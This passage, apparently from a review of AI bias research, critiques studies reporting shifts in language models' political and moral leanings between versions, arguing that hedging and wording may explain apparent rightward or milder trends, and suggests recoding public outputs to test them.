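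**Claims that don't hold up.** The difference between o1-mini and GPT-4o on moral dilemmas disappeared with better wording. Exchange rates between lives depend too much on the setting and on reasoning to describe a model by themselves, so a change in these rates between versions would mean little. Weber and colleagues' figures don't establish that GPT-4's opinions were less left-wing than GPT-3.5's, because milder answers could account for the whole difference. The link between capability and coherence isn't evidence of a trend over time, although such a trend may turn out to exist.

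Some reported shifts can't be judged yet, including the rightward shifts reported by Liu, Panwang and Gu, by Aksoy and colleagues, and in *Changing Tunes*. The similarity of the three results isn't confirmation, partly because two of the studies tested only OpenAI's models. *Changing Tunes* is more independent, since it used its own questions and tested models from three developers, but it also found more hedging. If newer models generally avoid strong statements, all three studies could have found a rightward shift even if no model switched from left-leaning to right-leaning answers.

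The series by Aksoy and colleagues is the easiest to check because its outputs are public. Anyone can recode the answers as agree or disagree, compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-5.2 on each statement, and see whether the shift remains.
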